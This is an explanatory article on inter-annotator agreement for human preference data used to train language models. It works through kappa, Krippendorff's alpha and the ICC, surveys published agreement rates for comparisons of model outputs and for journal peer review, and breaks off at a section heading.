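# Inter-annotator agreement as a measure of usable judgment signal

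## What is inter-annotator agreement, and why does it matter for training AI on human judgments?

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who independently judge the same items give the same answers. Psychologists, physicians and linguists have long measured it to find out whether they can draw any conclusions from a set of ratings. It gained another use when AI companies began to train language models on human judgments. Raters (also called annotators, labelers or coders) supply these judgments, and they often disagree, which affects how much a model can learn from them.

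*Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training models with human feedback gives a typical item. Two leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, received the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in tidy rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other rhymes loosely and jokes about a three-second memory. If one rater picks the first poem and another picks the second, one of them may have read carelessly, one may care more about metre than wit, or the poems may be about equally good and each rater chose more or less at random. One disagreement isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a match would show little either, since two raters choosing at random would agree half the time. Researchers therefore look at the agreement rate over many such pairs of responses.

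### How comparisons train a model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the procedure in three steps. First, raters write demonstrations, examples of the answers they would want to given prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Second, raters rank several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The researchers use these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters tend to prefer. Third, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the original model to raise its scores.

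The link between choices and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will split evenly. When one answer leads by one point, it predicts that 73% of raters will choose that answer, and a three-point lead raises the prediction to 95%. During training, the model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. The scores that minimize this penalty depend on how much the raters agree. If raters split evenly over the goldfish poems, their choices push the scores in opposite directions, and the penalty is smallest when both poems get the same score. If nine raters in ten choose the couplets,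 the penalty is smallest when the couplets lead by about 2.2 points. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

A comparison has far less content than a demonstration because it records one choice rather than a whole answer. But a model that imitates demonstrations learns to write roughly as its raters do, while training on comparisons can reward an answer that no rater could have written, as long as raters recognise it as better. In evaluations by Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred models that had gone through all three steps to models trained on demonstrations alone.

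### The generation–verification gap

Training AI on human judgments assumes that, as Lambert puts it, it is "far easier to judge than to generate". A diner who could not cook a passable risotto can usually tell a good one from a bad one, so a restaurant could improve its cooking by listening to such diners. The generation–verification gap is how much better someone is at judging the outputs of a task than at producing them. People disagree about how wide this gap is for human raters, and whether it exists at all on difficult work.

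The term covers several things. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. The paper is about language models, but the division also applies to people.

Someone who cannot recall a name may still recognise it in a list. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

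Computational gaps arise where checking a solution takes less work than finding one. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps half an hour to solve. As with facts, there is a right answer, and anyone who doubts a judge's verdict can check it against that answer.

The aesthetic gap is the gap between admiring Shakespeare's prose and writing it. Davidson and colleagues observe that people can recognise such work as great without being able to explain why, and that its quality is hard to measure objectively. The meal belongs in this category, and so mostly do judgments of which answer is more helpful, clearer or better written, though these also involve some factual checking.

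Models can be much better at choosing a helpful reply than at writing one. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether eight models could tell when a user's known preference should guide a recommendation and when circumstances ruled it out. The models handled both situations correctly in 23.6% to 66.4% of cases when choosing from four ready-made replies, but in 3.6% to 18.3% when writing their own. The two tests use different scoring rules, so these ranges do not show the exact size of the gap.

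### Why agreement counts as evidence

A researcher can check judgments about facts and computations against an answer key. The goldfish poems have no key, so the researcher needs indirect evidence that raters perceive anything real, and agreement provides it. If one answer is better in a way that people can perceive, every rater can see the same difference, so raters who work separately should agree more often than they would by chance. If they don't, either the difference is too faint to perceive or they are judging different things.

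Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), state the inference more cautiously. Consistent results across raters show that the raters understand the instructions similarly and will probably continue to apply them that way. Inconsistent results mean that some raters are wrong or that the categories do not suit the material. Artstein and Poesio compare inconsistent raters to witnesses who contradict one another, which leaves third parties unable to work out what happened.

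The inference depends on the raters working independently, since raters who confer can agree on any answer. It also depends on knowing how much agreement chance alone would produce. That amount varies from study to study, and most of the statistics in this field exist to account for it.

### The measures, on one set of ratings

Suppose two raters compare ten pairs of answers. For each pair, each rater chooses answer A, answer B or a tie. The ratings are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

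| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | A | tie | B | A | B | tie | B | A |
| Rater 2 | A | B | A | B | B | tie | A | tie | B | A |

The raters give the same answer on seven of the ten pairs, so their **agreement rate** is 70%. This figure is easy to understand and suits a reader who wants to know how often a second opinion would match the first. But it can't be compared between studies, because the agreement expected by chance varies. Two people who guess at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Artstein and Poesio add that uneven categories distort the rate further. If 95% of items belong to one category and raters assign labels at random in that proportion, they will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed rate of 90% would be worse than chance.

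**Cohen's kappa.** Jacob Cohen's statistic of 1960 corrects for this. With A for the agreement rate and C for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Cohen calculated C from how often each rater chose each label. In the table, each rater chose A four times, B four times and a tie twice. If they chose independently at those rates, they would both choose A with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, both choose B with probability 0.16, and both call a tie with probability 0.04. C is the sum of these, 0.36, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.53. Kappa is the usual choice when two raters sort the same items into unordered categories.

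With two options and no ties the formula simplifies. Let one rater choose each option half the time, and let the other choose the first option with any frequency q. Chance agreement is then ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ whatever q may be. Hence

κ = (A − ½) / ½ = 2A − 1.

When raters choose between two options and pick each equally often, an agreement rate of 75% corresponds to a kappa of 0.5. Most comparisons of model outputs come close to this case because researchers shuffle the order of the two answers, so neither position should win more often than the other. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.45 if the choices are balanced. This conversion is still roughly right when the choices are somewhat unbalanced. In a worked example by Artstein and Poesio, two raters agree on 70% of items, but one splits the items 40 to 60 between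 the two categories and the other splits them 30 to 70. Their kappa is 0.35, compared with the 0.40 that balanced choices would give.

**Weighted kappa.** Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. In the table, the raters contradict each other outright on pair 7, whereas on pairs 4 and 6 one of them saw a difference and the other saw none. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight according to its size and compares the average weight observed with the average expected by chance:

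weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement).

With linear weights, a disagreement between A and a tie counts as ½, and one between A and B counts as 1. The observed disagreement in the table is (½ + ½ + 1) / 10 = 0.20 and the expected disagreement is 0.48, so weighted kappa is 0.58. Quadratic weights, which reduce the smaller disagreement to ¼, raise it to 0.63. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales, such as marks from 1 to 7 or "much better" to "much worse".

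The choice of weights can change kappa considerably in real data. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) gives an example from a study in which three experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. The first two experts agreed on 69.7% of the recordings, and neither rated a recording normal that the other rated pathological. For their ratings, unweighted kappa is 0.55, linear weighted kappa is 0.66 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.77. Readers can learn little from a report that gives only one of these values without naming the weights.

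**Krippendorff's alpha.** Large rating projects seldom have two people judge everything. They have dozens of raters who each see a fraction of the items. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes a coefficient that accepts any number of raters, missing ratings, and categories, ranks or numbers alike:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two answers. If all differences count equally, alpha for the ten pairs is 0.55. If A, tie and B stand for 1, 2 and 3 and distance is the squared difference, alpha is 0.64. In one of Krippendorff's own examples, with four raters, twelve items and seven missing ratings, alpha is 0.743 for plain categories, 0.815 for ranks and 0.849 for numbers.

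Alpha also rests on a different idea of chance. Vanbelle and colleagues explain the alternatives with dice. In the first, each rater throws a fair die. In Cohen's version, each rater throws a die loaded to match that rater's habits. In Scott's pi, an older coefficient, all raters throw the same die, loaded to match the habits of the group. Alpha follows Scott, with a small correction for sample size. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to these measures, equates alpha for two raters and plain categories with Cohen's kappa, but Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that it approximates Scott's pi. Kappa and pi are equal only when both raters use each category equally often, as they happen to do in the table.

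**The intraclass correlation.** When raters give scores on a numerical scale, as psychologists' raters often do, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It treats each score as a sum of parts. In the notation of *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*, the score that rater j gives to item i is

xᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

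where μ is the overall average, s is how far the item stands above or below it, r is the rater's general leniency or severity, and e is everything left over. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from s. This is reliability in the strict sense, the proportion of variation in ratings that reflects stable differences between items. An ordinary correlation coefficient does a different job. If one rater always scores exactly one point higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly, yet the ICC for absolute agreement falls below 1 because the raters differ in leniency.

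Researchers estimate the ICC from three averages of squared deviations, or mean squares: MSB for the differences between items, MSR for the differences between raters, and MSE for the remainder. With n items and R raters, the reliability of a single rater is

ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (R − 1)·MSE + R·(MSR − MSE)/n].

For the ten pairs, scored 1, 2 and 3, MSB is 1.44, MSE is 0.33 and MSR is 0, since both raters average 2. The ICC is 0.65, which is close to the quadratic weighted kappa of 0.63 because the two measures are related. Vanbelle and colleagues note that statisticians devised quadratic kappa to describe agreement in a sample and only later showed that it estimates reliability.

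A companion formula gives the reliability of the raters' average score:

ICC(2,R) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (MSR − MSE)/n].

Here the reliability of the two raters' average is 0.79. It is higher than the reliability of either rater alone because averaging cancels part of each rater's error. In *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, three evaluators scored 132 chatbot answers to dental patients' questions, and the paper uses both the single-rater and the average version. A reader comparing two studies has to check which version each one gives, because the same ratings look considerably better under the average version.

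### High agreement with a kappa near zero

When nearly all items fall into one category, chance correction can leave kappa near zero even though raters almost always agree. Lu and colleagues had two raters check 400 situations from their test. One question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable, which was a check on the materials and separate from any judgment of which reply was better. One rater approved 397 of the 400 and the other approved 394. They gave the same answer 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010.

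Raters who approve 99.25% and 98.5% of items would agree on 97.77% of them by chance. The observed rate is slightly lower, so kappa is slightly below zero. One rater rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap. On a related question, one rater approved all 200 items and the other approved 199, which gave 99.5% agreement and a kappa of exactly 0. But when the same raters judged whether the user's preference applied in each situation, both answers were common, and 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985.

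Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most items, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it begins when one answer makes up more than about 60% of the total. Weighted kappa is also affected. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for scores on the form of summaries, although 78.6% of the scores matched exactly and the rest were within one point.

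James suggests reporting an alternative, Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one category dominates. For the 400 situations, AC1 is about 0.98. AC1 and kappa measure different things, so this is not the true figure, nor is the kappa of −0.010 an error. AC1 is high because the raters nearly always gave the same answer, while kappa is near zero because they showed no ability to pick out the same bad requests. With only nine rejections between them, they had little chance to show it. Items that barely vary in quality cannot reveal whether raters can detect quality. For the same reason, verbal scales that label a kappa of 0.5 "moderate" and one of 0.7 "substantial" do not transfer well between datasets. James notes that their thresholds have never been generally accepted.

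### What happens to ties

Balanced comparisons largely avoid the paradox, but ties complicate them. Some studies let raters call two answers equal, and others force a choice. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale in the style of the public leaderboard LMArena, which has "about the same" in the middle, with the eight-point scale, without a midpoint, used for early versions of Claude. When ties are allowed, the analyst has to decide how to treat them, and the ten pairs in the table show how much that decision affects measured agreement.

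| Treatment of ties | Pairs in agreement | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third possible answer | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Half credit when only one rater calls a tie | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| No tie option, and undecided raters toss a coin | 7.5 of 10 on average | 75% |
| Analyst drops every pair that either rater called a tie | 6 of 7 | 86% |

All four rows reflect the same opinions. Dropping every pair that at least one rater called a tie raises the agreement rate most, because raters agree least on those pairs. Correcting for chance does not remove this effect, since kappa also rises from 0.53 to 0.72 when the three pairs are dropped. Dropping only the pairs that both raters called a tie lowers the rate to 67%, because it removes an agreement. A rate computed without ties measures only how often raters agree when both have a definite preference. Two published rates are comparable only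 if both studies handled ties in the same way.

All of these statistics concern reliability, which is how consistently raters tell items apart. Validity is whether the ratings track the quality the study set out to measure. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for showing validity, since two observers can share a prejudice and agree on the wrong answer.

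## How often do people agree when they compare language-model outputs?

Published agreement rates for comparisons of language-model outputs range from 56%, when people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, to 84%, when they compared legal answers that researchers had selected to differ clearly in quality. A figure of about 73%, from two OpenAI papers, became a reference point early on. It depends a good deal on how those studies recruited raters, chose pairs and handled ties.

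### Where the figure of 73% comes from

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. Before seeing a post, raters wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean. Then they read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers calculated agreement only from which summary each rater preferred, ignoring the degree of confidence and leaving out comparisons in which either rater was indifferent. Raters agreed 72% of the time in the training data and 73% in the main evaluation of the finished models.

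Most training comparisons had only one rater, so the 72% figure comes from the minority that several people judged. About 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool.

The raters came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies. They began with paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Stiennon and colleagues kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. The raters could also discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room. The 72% therefore reflects selection and coaching, and the raters' judgments were not fully independent. Discussion can raise agreement considerably. When the researchers did the task themselves, they agreed with each other 73% of the time on one set of summaries, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

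Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues moved from summaries to the range of tasks OpenAI's customers requested. Of the prompts, 46% were requests to generate text, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas, and only 4% were requests for a summary. About 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, ranked the answers and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points).

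Ouyang and colleagues called these rates quite high given how complex the task was, and compared them with the 73% agreement among researchers in the earlier project. Agreement was therefore similar for hired raters and researchers judging Reddit summaries and for contractors judging responses to general requests. These three figures don't establish that people agree on about 73% of comparisons whatever the task.

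The match is weaker than it looks, because the two papers use different margins of error. Stiennon and colleagues report one standard error, whereas Ouyang and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals. The researchers' 73% agreement rate has a standard error of 4 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 65% to 81%.

The agreement rates of the two groups of contractors also differ by more than their margins of error. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why the unscreened raters agreed more often. If the two groups judged different answers, the unscreened raters may have had easier comparisons. The margins may also be too narrow, since each ranking yields many comparisons that are not independent. Ouyang and colleagues do not state how they counted ties either, so the 72.6% may not measure quite the same thing as the 72% from the summaries.

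### Higher and lower rates since 2025

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) put the usual range of agreement in earlier work at 60–75% and found a higher average of 78.4%. Three doctoral students, all native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science, judged 300 pairs of answers to Chinese prompts, choosing either answer or a tie. The three pairs of raters agreed on 76.7%, 78.7% and 80.0% of the items. With 300 items, each of these rates is uncertain by four or five points, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

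The variety of the answers probably helped raters agree. Jin and colleagues collected answers from 65 models, the largest several hundred times the size of the smallest. For each prompt, they sorted the answers into five clusters and kept one from each to keep the set varied. Two answers from such a set will often differ visibly in quality, whereas raters in a training project may have to choose between two attempts by the same model.

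*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) went further and selected pairs for a clear difference. About 30 models answered legal questions in Chinese, and legal annotators wrote a list of criteria for each question. Rules or a language model then scored the answers. A pair qualified only if the better answer scored at least 10% higher than the other and ranked in the top half. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, human raters agreed 79.2% of the time when ties counted and 83.9% when they did not. Agreement ranged from 65% for legal analysis to 96% for drafting documents, but the rate for each task type is based on a small number of pairs.

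Even so, the 84% is a useful indication of how often people agree under good conditions, with written criteria, a reference answer for every question, and pairs with a visible gap in quality. We can't infer from it how often two lawyers would agree about a random pair of answers, because the selection removed many of the close cases.

Agreement about persuasiveness is near the low end. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people who had passed two attention checks judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Pairs of people agreed 56.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. When both options are chosen equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 56% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.12. The attention checks make carelessness a less likely explanation. People may differ in what persuades them, or the arguments may have been about equally good.

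### Datasets with several raters per item

When more than two people judge an item, the agreement rate is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer. Stiennon and colleagues give an example of a hard case, in which seven raters compared two summaries of a post. The post is by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary covers more of the post but says that she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second. Seven people form 21 pairs, and 9 of them match, so agreement on this item is 43%. Agreement on a single item can fall below 50%, although people who guessed would average 50% over many items.

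The number of raters also changes how much disagreement a dataset appears to contain. Two raters who agree on 72% of items disagree on 28%. If a third rater of the same kind joins them, at least one of the three will dissent on 42% of items, and with four raters the figure is about half. A count of items on which "raters disagreed" is hard to interpret without knowing the number of raters.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the individual judgments behind two large public datasets. One of these, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of answers, mostly to requests from real users. Four people judged each pair, choosing an answer or a tie and saying whether their preferred answer was slightly or significantly better. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.268. On 39% of the pairs, raters preferred different answers and at least one rated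 their choice significantly better.

HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of answers, with three to five raters each. The raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of comparing the two directly, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the scores as the preference. Scores of 4 and 3 counted as a slight preference, 4 and 2 as a significant preference, and equal scores as a tie. By this method, weighted kappa was 0.389, and preferences diverged on 24% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues restored the items with the most disagreement, which the standard public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out, so agreement calculated from the public version would be higher.

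Both kappas are low, but they can't be compared directly with 73%. In a balanced choice between two options, a kappa of 0.27 would mean 63% agreement, and 0.39 would mean 69%. This conversion is rough because weighted kappa also accounts for how strongly people preferred an answer, but it suggests that raters in these datasets agreed somewhat less often than those in the two OpenAI projects. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in taste and to vague prompts.

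Three smaller studies from 2026 show how much agreement depends on the set of possible answers. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, three raters used three labels to judge each of 400 pairs of replies by a simulated caregiver to a person with dementia. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among several raters, was 0.52. Alpha was 0.59 with the labels treated as ordered.

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three raters compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths on four set criteria, using four labels, two of which were kinds of tie. All three chose the same label on 70 items, two of the three did on 25, and all three differed on 5. On average, two raters agreed 78.3% of the time, almost exactly the average that Jin and colleagues found. Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, because raters who used the four labels roughly equally would match by chance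 only a quarter of the time. The same rate from the doctoral students corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57 if they rarely called ties, or 0.68 if they called ties as often as they chose either answer. The paper concludes that such judgments are objectively decidable and not a matter of taste. That may be true of reasoning judged by fixed criteria, but it would not apply to a choice between two poems.

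In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers dropped the person who agreed least with the others, which raises the measured agreement. Alpha among the remaining five was 0.47. Most of their disagreements were mild, and in 63% of them one person called a tie while the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68.

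The alpha of 0.47 needs a further adjustment before comparison with other studies. The researchers recorded each verdict as the name of the preferred model or as a tie, which gives seven labels across the dataset but only three possible labels for any one pair. Alpha therefore underestimates how often people would agree by chance. If the six models did equally well and 30% of verdicts were ties, an alpha of 0.47 would mean that people agreed 56% of the time. Recording the same verdicts as "first answer", "second answer" or "tie" would give an alpha of only about 0.34. The meaning of the kappa of 0.68 also depends on the labels. It corresponds to 84% agreement if they were the two positions, and to about 73% if they were the names of the six models.

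### Which rates can be compared

The table gathers these results. Values marked ≈ follow from the published figures if raters chose each option equally often.

| Study and material | Raters | Ties | Agreement rate | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries, training data | Trained contractors | Left out | 72% | ≈ 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries, evaluation | Trained contractors | Left out | 73% | ≈ 0.46 |
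| Ouyang and colleagues, customers' prompts | Screened contractors | No rule given | 72.6% | ≈ 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, second group | Unscreened contractors | No rule given | 77.3% | ≈ 0.55 |
| Jin and colleagues, Chinese prompts | 3 doctoral students | Third option | 76.7–80.0% | ≈ 0.57 to 0.68 |
| Huang and colleagues, legal answers | Human raters, double-blind | Counted | 79.2% | – |
| Huang and colleagues, same check | Human raters, double-blind | Left out | 83.9% | ≈ 0.68 |
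| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, persuasive arguments | 288 people | Apparently none | 56.0% | alpha 0.118 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | 4 per pair | Middle of the scale | – | weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 3–5 per pair | Equal ratings | – | weighted kappa 0.389 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, care replies | 3 per pair | One of three labels | – | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
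| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, reasoning | 3 per pair | Two of four labels | 78.3% | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, chatbot answers | 5 per pair | Third option | – | alpha 0.47 |

The rates that count only definite choices between two options are the most directly comparable. People agreed 56% of the time on persuasive arguments, 72–73% on summaries and 84% on the selected legal answers. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.12, 0.45 and 0.68, respectively. The lowest and highest results both date from 2026, so the rates show no steady rise or fall over the years. The material and the choice of pairs seem to matter much more than the date.

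The 78% of Jin and colleagues and the 79% of Huang and colleagues are also comparable, because in both studies people could call a tie and judged Chinese texts written by models of very different sizes. The same researchers calculated the same kappa statistic for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but the MultiPref figure comes from comparisons and the HelpSteer2 figure from separate ratings. The remaining kappas and alphas involve different sets of labels, so their order in the table is not a ranking of how much people agreed.

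Agreement with a majority does not belong in the table. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model picked the same argument as the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed only 56% of the time. A majority vote is easier to match than one person's choice because it cancels some of the errors of individual voters, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model understood persuasion better than people do. The 72.0% happens to equal the rate of agreement between raters in the summarization data, but here it measures a model's agreement with a majority.

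### How often people agree with themselves

When two raters agree on 73% of comparisons, the rate alone does not show whether they disagree on the other 27% because they have firm but different preferences or because they answered partly at random. Researchers can find out by showing the same raters the same pairs again, since raters with firm preferences should repeat their choices more often.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on personal facts about the participant and the other did not. Ten people came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had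 called it "slightly better" (58.6%). The researchers then used only the "much better" judgments to test their models.

The conditions should have favoured consistency, because participants judged answers to their own questions, without having to guess what somebody else wanted, and a language model had selected pairs that differed substantially. But the sample is small, so the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because only ten people took part. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but with so few cases it could be due to chance.

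Not all the changes were reversals. All 75 original judgments favoured one answer, so answering "about the same" the second time also counted as inconsistent. Across the whole study, participants called a tie in 18% of cases. Someone who called ties at that rate and otherwise answered at random would choose the original side again only 41% of the time, well below the observed 68%.

A short calculation shows how self-agreement limits agreement between people. Suppose that a rater, asked about the same pair many times, would choose the first answer with probability p. Write the rater's leaning as d = 2p − 1, which is 1 for someone who always chooses the first answer, −1 for someone who always chooses the second, and 0 for someone who might as well toss a coin. If the answers on separate occasions are independent, then

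chance of the same answer twice = ½ + ½d²,

and for two raters with leanings d₁ and d₂,

chance that they agree = ½ + ½d₁d₂.

Over a set of items, the average product of two raters' leanings, d₁d₂, cannot exceed the average of their squared leanings. So in the long run, two raters can't agree with each other more often than they repeat their own choices, on average. If two raters have identical tastes and each chooses their usual favourite 80% of the time, each repeats an earlier choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They also agree with each other 68% of the time, so 32% of their choices differ even though their tastes are the same.

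The two rates together give an estimate of how much raters really have in common:

shared part = (2 × agreement between people − 1) / (2 × self-agreement − 1).

Suppose people agree with each other 72% of the time. If self-agreement is also 72%, the shared part is 1, and all of the disagreement comes from inconsistency. If self-agreement is 80%, the shared part is 0.73. At 90% it is 0.55, which means that nearly half of what raters consistently prefer is particular to them. This difference matters because collecting more judgments averages out inconsistency but won't make people with different tastes agree.

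The formula works only if both rates come from the same people and the same items, with ties treated the same way. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore shouldn't be combined with the 72% agreement between people on the summaries. The second rate is higher than the first only because the studies used different material and different rules for ties. The memory study can't supply both rates because each participant judged answers to their own questions. People may also remember their earlier choices, which would raise self-agreement without making their preferences any firmer.

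Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in PRISM, an existing dataset in which people score chatbot replies from 0 to 100. They found pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this standard, the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, but only 136 of all 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. The figures can differ this much if a few consistent people contributed many of the pairs and most people contributed only a few, so quoting either figure alone would be misleading.

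One person scored the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same accurate explanation about burying a geocache at 89 and later at 15. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no real preference about such replies and give a number because the task requires one. That seems plausible for greetings, although people may also use a 100-point scale differently from day to day. A rater who scores two replies at 80 and 70 one day and at 60 and 50 the next still prefers the same reply, so inconsistent scores do not necessarily mean inconsistent comparisons.

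Stiennon and colleagues checked whether their raters' standards changed during the project. In most batches they included comparisons between human-written summaries and those from one early model, and the proportion of times raters preferred each kind stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the group's standards were stable, but it doesn't show how often raters agreed with themselves, because they could change their minds about many individual pairs without changing the overall proportion.

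## How often do people agree in psychological rating studies?

Psychologists have long measured how well people agree on questions that have no answer key, such as whether a manuscript deserves publication, how good an employee is, or whether a face is attractive. In most of these studies, the reliability of a single judge is between about 0.2 and 0.7. The 73% agreement in the two OpenAI projects is about 0.45 after correcting for chance, so their raters agreed about as well as people in the psychological studies. The comparison is rough because the older studies report intraclass correlations, correlations between raters, or kappas, and converting these to a percentage of matching choices requires further assumptions.

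### Peer review of manuscripts

Peer review resembles the rating of model outputs more closely than most tasks psychologists have studied, since two or more people independently read the same text and judge its quality. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 reliability coefficients from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.40) when measured by intraclass or ordinary correlations. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.17.

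On the first figure, about a third of the variation in reviewers' scores reflects differences between manuscripts, and the rest is disagreement. If reviewers recommended acceptance half the time, the kappa would mean that they agreed on 58.5% of manuscripts, 8.5 points above chance. Bornmann and colleagues explain it as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would produce, which is easy to misread.

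Even the 0.34 average is probably too high. A second method, which gives large studies more weight, gives an average of 0.23. Reliability was lower in larger studies, falling from 0.40 to 0.34 as the number of manuscripts rose from 100 to 500. Bornmann and colleagues attribute this to publication bias, since small studies with poor agreement are unlikely to be published. Reliability was also higher in studies that did not describe their rating scale. Together, the number of manuscripts and whether the scale was described account for 87% of the variation between studies. Publication bias could also affect agreement checks in papers about language models, since many of these checks cover only a few hundred items.

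The meta-analysis found no effect of academic discipline or of hiding authors' names from reviewers. That is weak evidence that neither matters, because only 3 of the 44 coefficients in this part of the analysis came from double-blind review and only 7 from the natural sciences.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* disputes the idea that peer review is unreliable. Reviewers at the German journal it examined recommended revision more often than acceptance or rejection. Measured with an alternative to Cohen's kappa, their agreement was substantial for acceptance but not for rejection. This is another case of the kappa paradox, which may partly explain the 0.17. The objection applies less to the intraclass correlations, although they also fall when the manuscripts are all of similar quality.

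Some of the disagreement is deliberate. An editor who sends a paper to one specialist and one generalist wants two different opinions, and some researchers whom Bornmann and colleagues cite regard close agreement as a sign that the reviewers were too alike. Reviewers with similar expertise agreed much more in a trial with grant applications, where a few paid experts each read every proposal in their own subfield. Their ratings of the applicants, averaged over 4.3 readers per proposal, had a reliability of 0.88.

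### Supervisors' ratings and the meaning of disagreement

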